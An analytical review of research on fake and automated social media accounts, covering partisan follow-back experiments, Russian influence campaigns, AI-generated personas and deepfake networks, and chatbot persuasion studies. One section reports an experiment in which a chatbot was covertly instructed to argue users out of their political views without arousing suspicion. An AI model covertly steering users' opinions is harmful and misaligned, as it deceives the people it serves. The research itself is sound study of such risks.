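Brady and colleagues found that moral-emotional tweets can spread more easily among people who share the author's politics. The operator of a fake account can therefore benefit from appearing to share its audience's politics. The usual explanation is that people are more willing to follow an account that resembles them, an example of homophily, and more willing to believe its posts because they think the author is one of their own.

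Evidence that people follow accounts that seem to belong to their group does not prove that they believe what those accounts post. People also follow accounts out of curiosity, politeness or boredom, and a follow only makes an account's posts more likely to appear in their feed. Researchers have mostly studied following and belief separately, running fake accounts on Twitter for the first and showing headlines to survey participants for the second.

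### Following people on one's own side

Americans tend to connect online with people who vote as they do, but this does not prove that they choose their contacts by party. Supporters of the same party also tend to have similar ages, interests and home regions, and platforms may recommend like-minded accounts to them.

*Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) used eight fake accounts, made to look like ordinary people's, to isolate the effect of party. Four identified as Democrats and four as Republicans. Two on each side signalled their party strongly, with a candidate's name in the profile, and the other two did so more weakly. Each account began with about 1,000 politically neutral followers and retweeted posts from its own side.

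The researchers found Twitter users who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC and estimated their politics from the websites they linked to. They randomly assigned one of the eight accounts to follow each user and recorded who followed back. They planned to follow 6,000 people over 14 days, but Twitter stopped the accounts from following anyone else after two days, when they had followed 842.

Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that supported their own party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5), which implies follow-back rates of roughly 14% and 5%. Strong party signals worked no better than weak ones, and Democrats and Republicans behaved alike.

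This is good evidence that shared politics in itself makes people more willing to connect with a stranger. But about six in seven people ignored an account from their own side. The participants were politically active and half had fewer than 65 followers, so they may have been more likely than most people to notice a new follower. Twitter's intervention suggests that an operator could not easily use the same method on a large scale.

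Twitter users also block accounts that support the opposing party, and *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (2024) attributes some of the partisan sorting on the platform to this blocking. A fake account that picks a side may therefore gain followers in one group and lose access to the other.

*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (2025) found no reliable evidence that shared politics makes people more willing to reply to someone who corrects them. In a survey experiment, shared politics made participants about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would reply, which was not statistically significant, while an existing social connection made them about 8 points more likely. A field experiment also found no reliable effect of shared politics.

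### Where a first connection leads

Following one account can affect which others a person comes across. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this with 15 automated Twitter accounts called drifters. The drifters tweeted, liked, replied and followed at random according to the same fixed probabilities, so they had no political preferences. They differed only in the first account they followed, which was a news source on the left, centre-left, centre, centre-right or right. Three drifters started from each source, and they ran from 10 July to 1 December 2019.

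Drifters that started with a strongly partisan source gained followers faster than those that started in the centre, and the right-wing group gained them fastest. The right-wing drifters also ended up in the most tightly connected networks. Almost 15% of the links in their feeds came from sources known for false or misleading stories, more than in any other group. This figure excludes Breitbart News, the outlet they had followed first. The left-wing drifters gradually moved towards the centre.

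Chen and colleagues compared what the drifters' contacts posted with what Twitter showed in the drifters' feeds. They found no strong or consistent political bias in the feeds, so the differences came mainly from the accounts each drifter was connected to.

An operator could benefit from this process, because someone who follows one partisan persona may go on to meet others. The accounts that partisan drifters followed had higher bot scores than those that centrist drifters followed, but the scores came from Botometer, which often mistakes people for bots. The drifters' first connections were also well-known news outlets, and following a fake account with few contacts might not lead to others.

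The experiment was small. One centre-left drifter ended up among conservatives, and one centre-right drifter moved left after following CNN by chance. The comparison of follower growth used nearly 400 observations per group, but these were repeated counts of the same three accounts, so the result is less certain than the statistics suggest.

### Believing people on one's own side

Experiments on belief have mostly used news outlets as the source. Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, asked 10,541 people to rate the reliability of misleading headlines. Some saw the headlines under the names of real liberal outlets, some under real conservative ones, and some with no outlet. Excluding moderates, the average rating was 3.65 when the outlet shared the participant's politics, 3.38 when it did not,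 and 3.40 when there was no outlet. A like-minded outlet raised the rating by about 0.17 standard deviations, while an opposing one made no difference.

Readers may trust real outlets on their own side because of past experience, so the researchers ran a second experiment with invented outlets. They gave 790 American liberals and conservatives a short description that presented an outlet as liberal or conservative and as credible or not, with a graphic that rated its credibility.

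The outlet's credibility mattered much more than shared politics. Participants rated the misleading headlines 1.51 points higher when the outlet was credible and 0.53 points higher when it shared their politics. Shared politics had a larger effect when the outlet was credible, raising ratings by 0.75 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.23 points for other outlets (p = 0.07).

Traberg and colleagues conclude that similarity influences people only when the source is credible. However, the 0.23-point effect for sources that aren't credible may be small but real, so their data support the slightly weaker claim that similarity matters less for those sources.

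On social media, readers may infer a stranger's credibility from the stranger's politics. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes research in which people rated politically like-minded sources as more credible, which helped explain why they found false headlines from those sources more accurate. A fake account could therefore gain some credibility by appearing to share a reader's politics.

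*Epistemic spillovers* (2019) found signs of this in a task that had nothing to do with politics. Participants classified shapes and could consult sources whose political views and skill they had learned about. Some sources were accurate and others answered at random. When a source disagreed with them, participants changed their answer this often:

| Source | Shared the participant's politics | Did not |
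|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 62% | 58% |
| Answered at random | 57% | 42% |

A like-minded source that answered at random was about as influential as an accurate one with opposing views. Shared politics seems to have mattered most for the unreliable sources, the reverse of Traberg and colleagues' result. A likely reason is that Traberg's participants received a clear credibility rating, while people in the shape task had to judge for themselves who was good at it, and politics may have biased them. The shape task is closer to social media in this respect, but this analysis included only 70 people, and changing an answer about a shape is easier than changing a political belief.

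None of these experiments used a fake person on a social media platform. To test the second part of the explanation directly, researchers could show people the same false claim from a persona either inside or outside their group, then measure how much they believe it.

Like-minded followers might also influence a person without posting anything. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025) found that Twitter users who thought their followers shared their politics also shared more news that suited their side. Two further experiments confirmed that the imagined audience affects sharing. Fake followers could therefore encourage someone to post more partisan material, though the studies did not test this. The evidence on false news was inconsistent.

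### Invented Americans and borrowed faces

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation whose links McLoughlin and colleagues studied, ran accounts in the names of invented Americans with a wide range of political views. Some, such as Blacktivist, posed as Black activists. This impersonation needed staff who could write as members of each group. Ng's homophily rule would be a poor way to find it, because the rule compares accounts' affiliations and these accounts' affiliations were false.

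Generative AI has since made it cheap to give such personas a face and a voice. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes at least 304 TikTok accounts that posted AI-made videos of Trump supporters. In three of the videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court told viewers that anyone who supported Trump had just made a friend. The captions were identical, including the clumsy English. An advertising start-up estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to make.

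Some accounts seemed to experiment with appearance. In one account's 37 videos, the speaker's looks changed six times, including her hair and eye colour. A Purdue University researcher suggested that such small changes might be attempts to reach particular audiences. Another persona, whose video Trump reposted, had more than 51,000 followers. She spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two videos and an American accent the next day.

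The investigation did not establish who ran the accounts. TikTok reviewed all 304, found no sign of a covert influence operation and concluded that they were spammers seeking engagement. Neither the newspaper nor the researchers it consulted found similar left-leaning networks.

Money is a plausible motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes "Jessica Foster", an AI-made soldier with no public record of military service. Her account mixed pro-Trump posts with pictures of her feet. According to the newspaper, many such accounts combine patriotism with soft-core pornography to attract viewers and make money. Other personas dress as police officers or, according to The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026), immigration agents. A uniform can signal both group membership and authority, so it is hard to tell which one attracted a follower.

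Thousands of commenters on these accounts seemed to believe the women were real. This suggests that the disguise works, although bots may have written some of the comments. It is not evidence that the commenters adopted political views from the accounts, since many probably held those views already.

In *Stolen Faces*, Bridgman, Chan and colleagues (2026) identified a network of 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts that targeted Canadians with clips taken from real influencers, some of them Canadian. The operators replaced the influencers' voices with AI-generated ones and redrew their lips to match. In one case, they took 21 seconds from an American woman's video about dating and made her appear to discuss job losses in Canada, US tariffs and a referendum in Alberta.

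Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views. Roughly 84% of the videos were about Canada. One false story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump, drew 5.1 million views, nearly a quarter of the total. The accounts did not disclose the use of AI in any of the videos, and TikTok labelled only 4% of those built on real creators' footage.

Bridgman and colleagues conclude that the operators were almost certainly outside North America, because they posted and registered accounts at times that did not fit its time zones. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, but the network's purpose is unknown. Unlike the pro-Trump personas, it had no visible way of making money. Its messages conflicted. Six videos on one Instagram account used the same clip of a creator, who appeared to claim in one that Canada's economy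 was collapsing and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States. An operator trying to win Canadians over to one view would probably have been more consistent. The scripts fit better with an attempt to attract attention or cause division, or with software that wrote them without much supervision.

The follow-back experiment is a poor guide to how this network found its audience. About 82% of the network's views, or 18 million, came from TikTok. It had around 30,500 followers there registered in Canada and the United States, who made up most of its following. Each of them would have had to watch nearly 600 of the videos to account for all those views. Many of the views therefore probably came from non-followers to whom TikTok recommended the videos, so the first part of the explanation may not apply to personas on TikTok.

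### What happened when X revealed accounts' locations

A simple way for an account to fake similarity to Americans is to claim to be American while operating from elsewhere. On 22 November 2025, X began showing on each profile the country or region from which the account seemed to operate, based on its internet addresses. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) used this change to study accounts whose claimed location did not match the one X displayed.

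The researchers began with 2.9 million accounts from data collected before the change, so that users could not have edited their profiles in response to it. A language model selected the accounts whose profiles gave a US location and mentioned US politics, which left 261,250. The researchers counted an account as mismatched if X displayed a location outside the United States, and found 4,100 eligible mismatched accounts. For comparison, they randomly chose 4,100 accounts that X placed inside the country.

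A mismatch does not prove deception. Americans who live abroad and people who use a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, can also have one. The definition also included 41 accounts in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, because X lists those territories separately from the United States.

Before the change, the mismatched accounts were newer than the others and had fewer followers. They posted more misleading content and more about scams and cryptocurrency, but they did not lean further left or right, and their posts were less toxic. Many seem to have been run more for money than for politics.

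Chuai and colleagues measured the effect with difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups change over the same period. Suppose mismatched accounts go from 100 posts a week to 80, while matched accounts go from 100 to 92 for unrelated reasons. Without the new feature, the mismatched accounts would presumably have gone to 92 as well, so the estimated effect is a fall of 13% (80/92 − 1).

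The researchers applied this method to 1.3 million posts and 3.6 million replies from seven weeks before the change to 14 weeks after it. The activity of mismatched accounts fell by 13.1% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 11.2% to 15.0%). The fall grew over the first four weeks and then levelled off. It varied greatly by region:

| Where X placed the account | Accounts | Change in activity | 95% confidence interval |
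|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,079 | −1.0% | −4.3% to 2.5% |
| Asia | 1,069 | −24.4% | −27.3% to −21.4% |
| Africa | 915 | −29.2% | −32.8% to −25.4% |
| North America outside the US | 644 | −4.4% | −8.1% to −0.5% |
| South America | 254 | −4.7% | −10.1% to 1.0% |
| Australia and Oceania | 139 | −6.6% | −14.4% to 2.0% |

More than half of the mismatched accounts were in regions where activity changed little. Chuai and colleagues argue that many of these users may really have moved from the United States, and that this is less likely for users in Africa or Asia. If so, the feature mainly discouraged users who had lied about their location.

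The design supports a causal effect on activity fairly well. The two groups followed similar trends in the seven weeks before the change, and the result held up in several alternative analyses. But X did not randomise who received the feature, so something else that affected the mismatched accounts at the same time could explain part of the fall.

Enforcement by X is one possible explanation for the 13% fall. When the researchers later checked, X had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts (3.0%) and 14 of the others (0.3%), but its data did not show when. So few suspensions could explain much of the fall only if those accounts had posted far more than average, as spammers often do. X could also have used its location data to restrict accounts in ways that outsiders cannot see. Such restrictions might have affected Africa and Asia most, so the regional pattern does not rule them out.

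The study is less informative about whether readers care where an account is. Reposts and replies per post did not change detectably (−1.2%, with a confidence interval from −6.7% to 4.6%). If Americans had engaged with these accounts because they seemed American, exposing them should have reduced engagement. But X shows the location on the profile page, not beside each post, so many readers probably never saw it. Showing locations beside posts to a random half of users would be a much better test.

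Mismatched accounts also sent 10.3% fewer replies to people in the United States, and 16.9% fewer toxic ones. Chuai and colleagues contrast this with replies to people elsewhere, which did not fall significantly. However, those replies fell by an estimated 5.2%, and the confidence interval included a fall of 10.3%, so the decline may have been the same for both groups. Chuai and colleagues warn against treating a mismatch as proof of wrongdoing, which is important because people already tend to think their political opponents are bots.

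### How TikTok sorts its users

Like-minded people can end up seeing the same posts even if no campaign has targeted them. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used 68 automated accounts that connected through the United States to measure how TikTok brings this about. They assigned each account an interest, such as vaccines, climate change, the flat-earth theory or US politics, and usually one side to take on it.

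Most accounts began by searching for videos that matched their interest and side, then watching, liking and bookmarking 25 of them. After a day of inactivity, each account spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's main feed for 15 days. A language model selected the videos that suited the account, and the account watched and liked those and skipped the rest. The accounts also liked cooking videos, which the researchers included as a neutral comparison.

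The results varied greatly by topic. Among accounts that started only with US politics, political videos soon made up about 60% to 80% of the feed, and most came from the side the account preferred. Across the eight accounts in each group, the feed included 5,117 videos on US politics, 735 on the flat-earth theory, 126 on vaccines and only six on climate change. Cooking videos eventually took over for the other three topics.

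One would expect a system that shows people more of what they like to sort political videos, even without bots. Another four accounts liked videos from both sides equally, and TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning videos. The researchers note that this may reflect which political videos were popular at the time.

The accounts were new, and each signaled its interest very strongly by watching, liking and bookmarking every matching video. Real people have more varied tastes and often watch videos without reacting, so TikTok may sort them more slowly. The results also apply only to the United States in September 2025 and January 2026.

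If a fake persona's viewers mostly share its politics, that therefore does not show that the operator targeted them, because TikTok's algorithm may have recommended the videos to them anyway. For the same reason, the location of the network's followers is weak evidence of targeting in the Canadian case. The scripts are better evidence, because the network's operators chose to make 84% of the videos about Canada.

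## What exposure to campaigns changes

People who see a partisan campaign often already agree with it, which makes its effect on them hard to measure. Two studies of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts reduced this problem by surveying the same people more than once and checking which of the agency's accounts had reached them. The agency's staff wrote as invented Americans, so the studies are evidence about inauthentic accounts, not specifically about bots.

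### Who saw the Russian accounts

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a survey of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling company YouGov questioned them three times between April and October 2016, and asked after the presidential election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected everything posted in the eight months before the election by the accounts each person followed, 1.2 billion tweets in all. They then used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to count the tweets from those accounts in each person's feed.

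About 63% of the participants had at least one tweet from the Russian campaign in their feeds, which suggests that the campaign could have reached 32 million American adults. But 1% of the participants, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most of these tweets reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

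In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The Russian tweets were roughly 3% of the total from these three sources. Nobody knows how many of the Russian tweets people read, because the researchers could see only what was available in each feed.

### Beliefs and votes

The survey asked people about their general ideology and their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. It also asked where they thought Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton stood, to measure how far apart the candidates seemed. Eady and colleagues tested whether people with more Russian tweets in their feeds had changed their answers more. They found no such relationship for any of the 18 outcomes after correcting for the number of tests.

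For votes, they compared each person's preferred candidate in April with their vote in November. They estimated that exposure changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, a tiny shift in Clinton's favour, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

The top of that interval, 0.78 points, is not directly comparable to Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, because a person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, and because the estimate covers only Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If Wisconsin was typical and Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, a shift of 0.78 points among them would have moved the state's margin by 0.78 × 2 × 0.21, or about 0.33 points, less than half of Trump's lead there. The same shift would have exceeded his lead of about 0.23 points in Michigan, but he would still have won the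 presidency without that state. The calculation leaves out Facebook and anything people heard second-hand.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter gave them the identities of 4,256 Russian accounts, so they could see which respondents had interacted with one. Interaction meant liking, retweeting or following a Russian account, or having a friend who mentioned one in a tweet.

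The researchers looked at six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the opposing party
- whether they would mind working closely with its supporters or having one marry into the family
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten questions on political issues
- how many political accounts they followed
- how many of those accounts were on their own side

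Contact with a Russian account had no significant association with any of them.

About 19% of the participants had interacted with a Russian account, but these interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. The best predictor of interaction was how strongly a person's network leaned towards their own party. Bail and colleagues suggest that the Russian accounts may have failed to polarise people because they mostly reached people who were already polarised.

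### How small an effect the studies could detect

A failure to find an effect, or null result, is informative only if the study was precise enough to have found one. When researchers compare two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, they have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which allows for bad luck in sampling.

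Bail and colleagues' main analysis left out anyone who had contact with a Russian account before October, so it compared just 44 people who made contact during the month with 1,106 who did not. Their longer analysis covered February 2016 to April 2018 but measured only ideology. The table applies the formula to both analyses.

| Comparison | People with contact | People without | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
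|---|---|---|---|
| One month, any contact | 44 | 1,106 | 0.43 standard deviations |
| Two years, at least one contact | 213 | 1,017 | 0.21 |
| Two years, at least two contacts | 110 | 1,120 | 0.28 |
| Two years, at least three contacts | 67 | 1,163 | 0.35 |

Bail and colleagues' models also adjust for differences between participants, so they may be somewhat better at detecting effects than these figures suggest. But the average effect of repetition on perceived truth in experiments is 0.37, and a simple comparison of the two groups in the first row would miss an effect of that size about one time in three.

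The 2016 study was more precise. Eady and colleagues used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out effects of a chosen size or larger in either direction. They ruled out effects above 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of the 18 outcomes.

This is good evidence against a large effect on the people the campaign reached, but effects on political attitudes are usually smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Eady and colleagues cite a large experiment in which targeted political issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. If Russian tweets had an effect of 0.05, a simple comparison would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

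Bail and colleagues also could not count Russian tweets that a participant's friends had retweeted, because Twitter had deleted them. They judged from a sensitivity analysis that this was unlikely to matter, but retweets were the main way Russian tweets reached people in 2016. Some of the 1,106 people "without contact" had probably seen Russian posts, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

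Neither study could assign exposure at random. Surveying the same people repeatedly accounts for differences between them that stay constant, such as upbringing, but not for differences in how their views were already changing. If the people who saw Russian accounts were becoming more moderate for other reasons, that trend could hide a polarizing effect of the accounts.

The results also depend on whom the campaign reached. A committed Trump supporter cannot become much more likely to vote for him, so the same tweets might have had more effect on undecided people. Bail and colleagues' sample excluded independents.

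There is some contrary evidence. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper, which found that users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after Russian accounts contacted them. The working paper's results are also correlational, and a change in how often people tweet doesn't necessarily mean their opinions changed.

### Why conversations with chatbots have larger effects

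Experiments with AI chatbots in 2026 found much larger effects on opinion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had British participants discuss a policy by text with either an AI model or a person, typically for about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved participants' agreement with the policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised over three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

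These participants had agreed to discuss a policy as part of a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks before the experiment began. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

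For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their view of the policy whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Everyone else used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
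| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

One reason for the gap is that the covert message often did not reach participants. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had encountered it, the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to give the chatbot more chances to bring it up.

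But the scarcity of persuasive messages explains only part of the gap. The covert instructions raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who received one because of the instructions, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as people whose chats suggested few, but their opinions did not change more.

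The timing of the surveys may also have contributed. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while a covert message might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose last opening came within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect was larger, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation. These people may also have differed from the others in other ways.

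Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so a covert campaign on abortion or immigration would probably achieve less. But they deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a company willing to argue more forcefully might achieve more, though its campaign would also be easier to detect. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to recommend it.

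### How a feed differs from a chat

Neither the 1-point nor the 21-point figure estimates the effect of posts by fake accounts. People in a persuasion experiment stay in the conversation and read the replies, whereas people scrolling through a feed can ignore a post. In the survey experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, people looked at a post for up to 43% longer when it had comments, whether the comments supported or opposed it. This suggests that attention varies a good deal even when a researcher has asked people to look at a post.

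A chatbot can also answer a person's particular objection and supply a lot of information quickly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, so short messages can persuade people within a conversation, but most posts are not part of one.

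In a feed, one post from a campaign can reach thousands of people without any of them having to ask about the subject, and it can seem to come from a friend, a doctor or a crowd. A fake account could also combine posts with conversation by replying to individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations. The target would have to keep answering, though, and Velez and colleagues' results suggest that political conversations are rare when nobody pays people to have them.

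The experiment on copied and reworded posts is still the closest test of a campaign-like feed, and it did not reliably change belief in the campaigns' stories.

### Storm-1516 and what people say about Zelenskyy

A campaign might change what people talk about without changing what they believe. Communication researchers use the term agenda setting for the influence of news coverage on which issues people think about, and which aspects of them. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) measured this effect in *State-sponsored agenda setting* for Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that passes invented stories through influencers and fake news sites.

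Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign released 11 stories claiming that Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife had bought extravagant things, including a Bugatti sports car, yachts, a French vineyard and the Cartier jewellery. These stories were unusually easy to trace. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugatti together before, but anyone discussing the car story was likely to use the word "Bugatti".

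For each story, the researchers used a monitoring service to count the posts on X that named Zelenskyy or his wife, and the share of them that also contained the story's keywords. They did this for the week after the story's release, the four weeks before it and the four weeks that followed. They then fitted an equation of the form

*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *B*ₜ

where *y*ᵢₜ is the share for story *i* in week *t*, *a*ᵢ is the story's average share before its release, and *B*ₜ is the average change in week *t* across all 11 stories. *B*ₜ is zero for the weeks before the release.

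They applied the same method to Google searches, using Google's index of search interest. They also had a language model classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple to see whether talk of corruption in general had increased. The table's top row gives the starting share, and the other rows give the change from it in percentage points. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

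| Period | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts accusing or implying corruption | Searches with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |
| Four weeks later | +0.3* | +0.7* | +0.3* |

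On average, nearly 8% of posts about Zelenskyy in the first week concerned the new story. At roughly 75,000 posts about him a day over the period, that would be about 40,000 posts in a typical week, although the volume varied enormously. The Google result is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 10 points, but it suggests that people outside the campaign were curious enough to look the story up.

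The evidence that the campaign caused the rise in keywords is strong, because it is hard to think of another reason why thousands of people would suddenly connect Zelenskyy with a Bugatti. The rise in talk of corruption, however, could have other causes. For example, if the campaign released stories when Western politicians were already arguing about aid to Ukraine, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

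In a test on 299 posts, the language model missed 42% of those that human coders classed as alleging corruption. The true shares may therefore be higher than those in the table, but this would affect the comparison between weeks only if the model was better or worse at recognising the invented stories than other accusations.

Each burst was short, and averaged over the full 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised the share of posts about corruption from roughly 10% to 11%. Warren and colleagues note that the campaign released about one known story a week on various subjects. They estimate that if all of them did as well as these 11, the campaign would have had a continuing influence on 7% to 10% of discussion of its chosen topics. This estimate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to discover a story that spread than one that nobody shared, and tales of yachts and sports cars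 may attract more attention than the campaign's other stories.

The figures count posts, and a person can post about a story without believing it. A post that mocks the Bugatti claim still contains the keyword, and someone who doubts the claim may search for it to check. Classifying the posts partly solves this problem, because it separates accusations from fact-checks, which made up only 0.3% of posts about Zelenskyy. But people who already thought he was corrupt may have written most of the accusations. To learn whether the stories changed anyone's view of him, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after a release.

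The study is also weak evidence about bots. The French government's analysts did not find bot networks spreading Storm-1516's stories widely and attributed most of the spread to paid influencers. When Warren and colleagues excluded the fifth of accounts with the fewest followers, which are more likely to be bots, the effects stayed the same or grew. The study mainly measured the effect of invented stories that people with large audiences passed on.

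### Bots and the news agenda

Studies of bots have had to rely on weaker evidence. In *Social bots as agenda-builders*, Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues (2026) analysed over 935,000 tweets about Ohio's 2022 elections from campaigns, newspapers, the public and accounts they classified as bots. Bots' tweets were most closely linked to negative sentiment in the campaigns' messages and had little measurable connection with newspapers' tweets. Arceneaux told the radio station WVXU (2026) that bots "drove" negative tone in every analysis.

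"Drove" is stronger than the evidence supports, because candidates and bots respond to the same debates and scandals, and both are likely to become more negative as an election approaches. The finding about newspapers goes against the common worry that journalists mistake bot activity for public interest, but it covers only one state in one year.

In *Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison compared the COVID-19 topics that Twitter bots amplified with later coverage by news outlets across the political spectrum. Timing can rule out some explanations, since coverage on Tuesday cannot have caused a bot's post on Monday, but it doesn't by itself show that bots influenced the press. If a regulator approves a vaccine on Monday afternoon, bots may post about it within minutes and newspapers the next morning, even if no journalist has seen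 the bots' posts.

A Canadian study shows how easily a correlation can lead to a claim about influence. Sophia Melanson Ricciardone's article in The Conversation, *How AI bots spread misinformation online and undermine democratic politics*, describes comparing bot and human tweets about the SNC-Lavalin affair between 14 March and 9 April 2019. The affair concerned accusations that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had pressed the attorney general to intervene in a criminal case against an engineering company.

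Ricciardone found that bot and human tweets were 75% similar on the first day and 92% similar two weeks later. Phrases such as "Liberal coverup" appeared often in both. McMaster University's *Unmasking the bots* presents this as evidence that bots shaped the conversation.

The similarity would look the same if the bots had copied people, or if both had copied headlines. Ricciardone used regression to see which group influenced the other, but a regression with one explanatory variable fits equally well whichever variable the researcher treats as the cause. Retweets make the direction of influence even harder to establish, because a bot that retweets a person produces a perfect match. A better test would record which group used each phrase first and whether the people who adopted it had seen it in a bot's tweet.

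### Whether propaganda can work without persuading

Warren and colleagues argue that studies of beliefs and votes may have looked for the wrong effect, partly because people often hear a campaign's message second-hand. Suppose that seeing a false story directly shifts opinion by 0.05 standard deviations and hearing about it from friends shifts it by 0.04. A comparison of the two groups would show a difference of only 0.01, although the campaign had changed both. This could help explain the null results, but only if second-hand messages persuade people nearly as well as the originals, which nobody has measured for these campaigns.

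Linvill also argues that politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. Warren and colleagues cite research that found members of the US Congress were more likely to follow the issues their supporters discussed on Twitter than to set the agenda themselves. A burst of posts about Zelenskyy's yachts could therefore look like public anger about aid to Ukraine.

Some politicians have repeated the stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story and said that anyone who voted to fund Ukraine was funding a corrupt scheme. JD Vance, now the US vice-president, repeated one of Storm-1516's stories, according to Meduza. But a politician who already opposes aid may repeat a story because it is useful, so these cases do not show that the stories changed anyone's position.

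There is good evidence that Storm-1516 changed what people discussed on X for about a week at a time, but whether this changed any policy is unknown. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Linvill said that any marketing company would be proud of an 8% share of a conversation. But a company would also check whether sales had risen. Researchers could run a similar check by asking congressional staff, in the weeks before and after a story appears, what their voters think of Ukraine, and comparing the answers with polls. Without such a test, the theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters could call a campaign successful whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

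Eady and colleagues also suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Doubts about that election, they argue, may have made some people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. They did not test this idea, and the doubts had many other sources, including Russian hacking. If they are right, exaggerated reports of a campaign's power can add to its effect.
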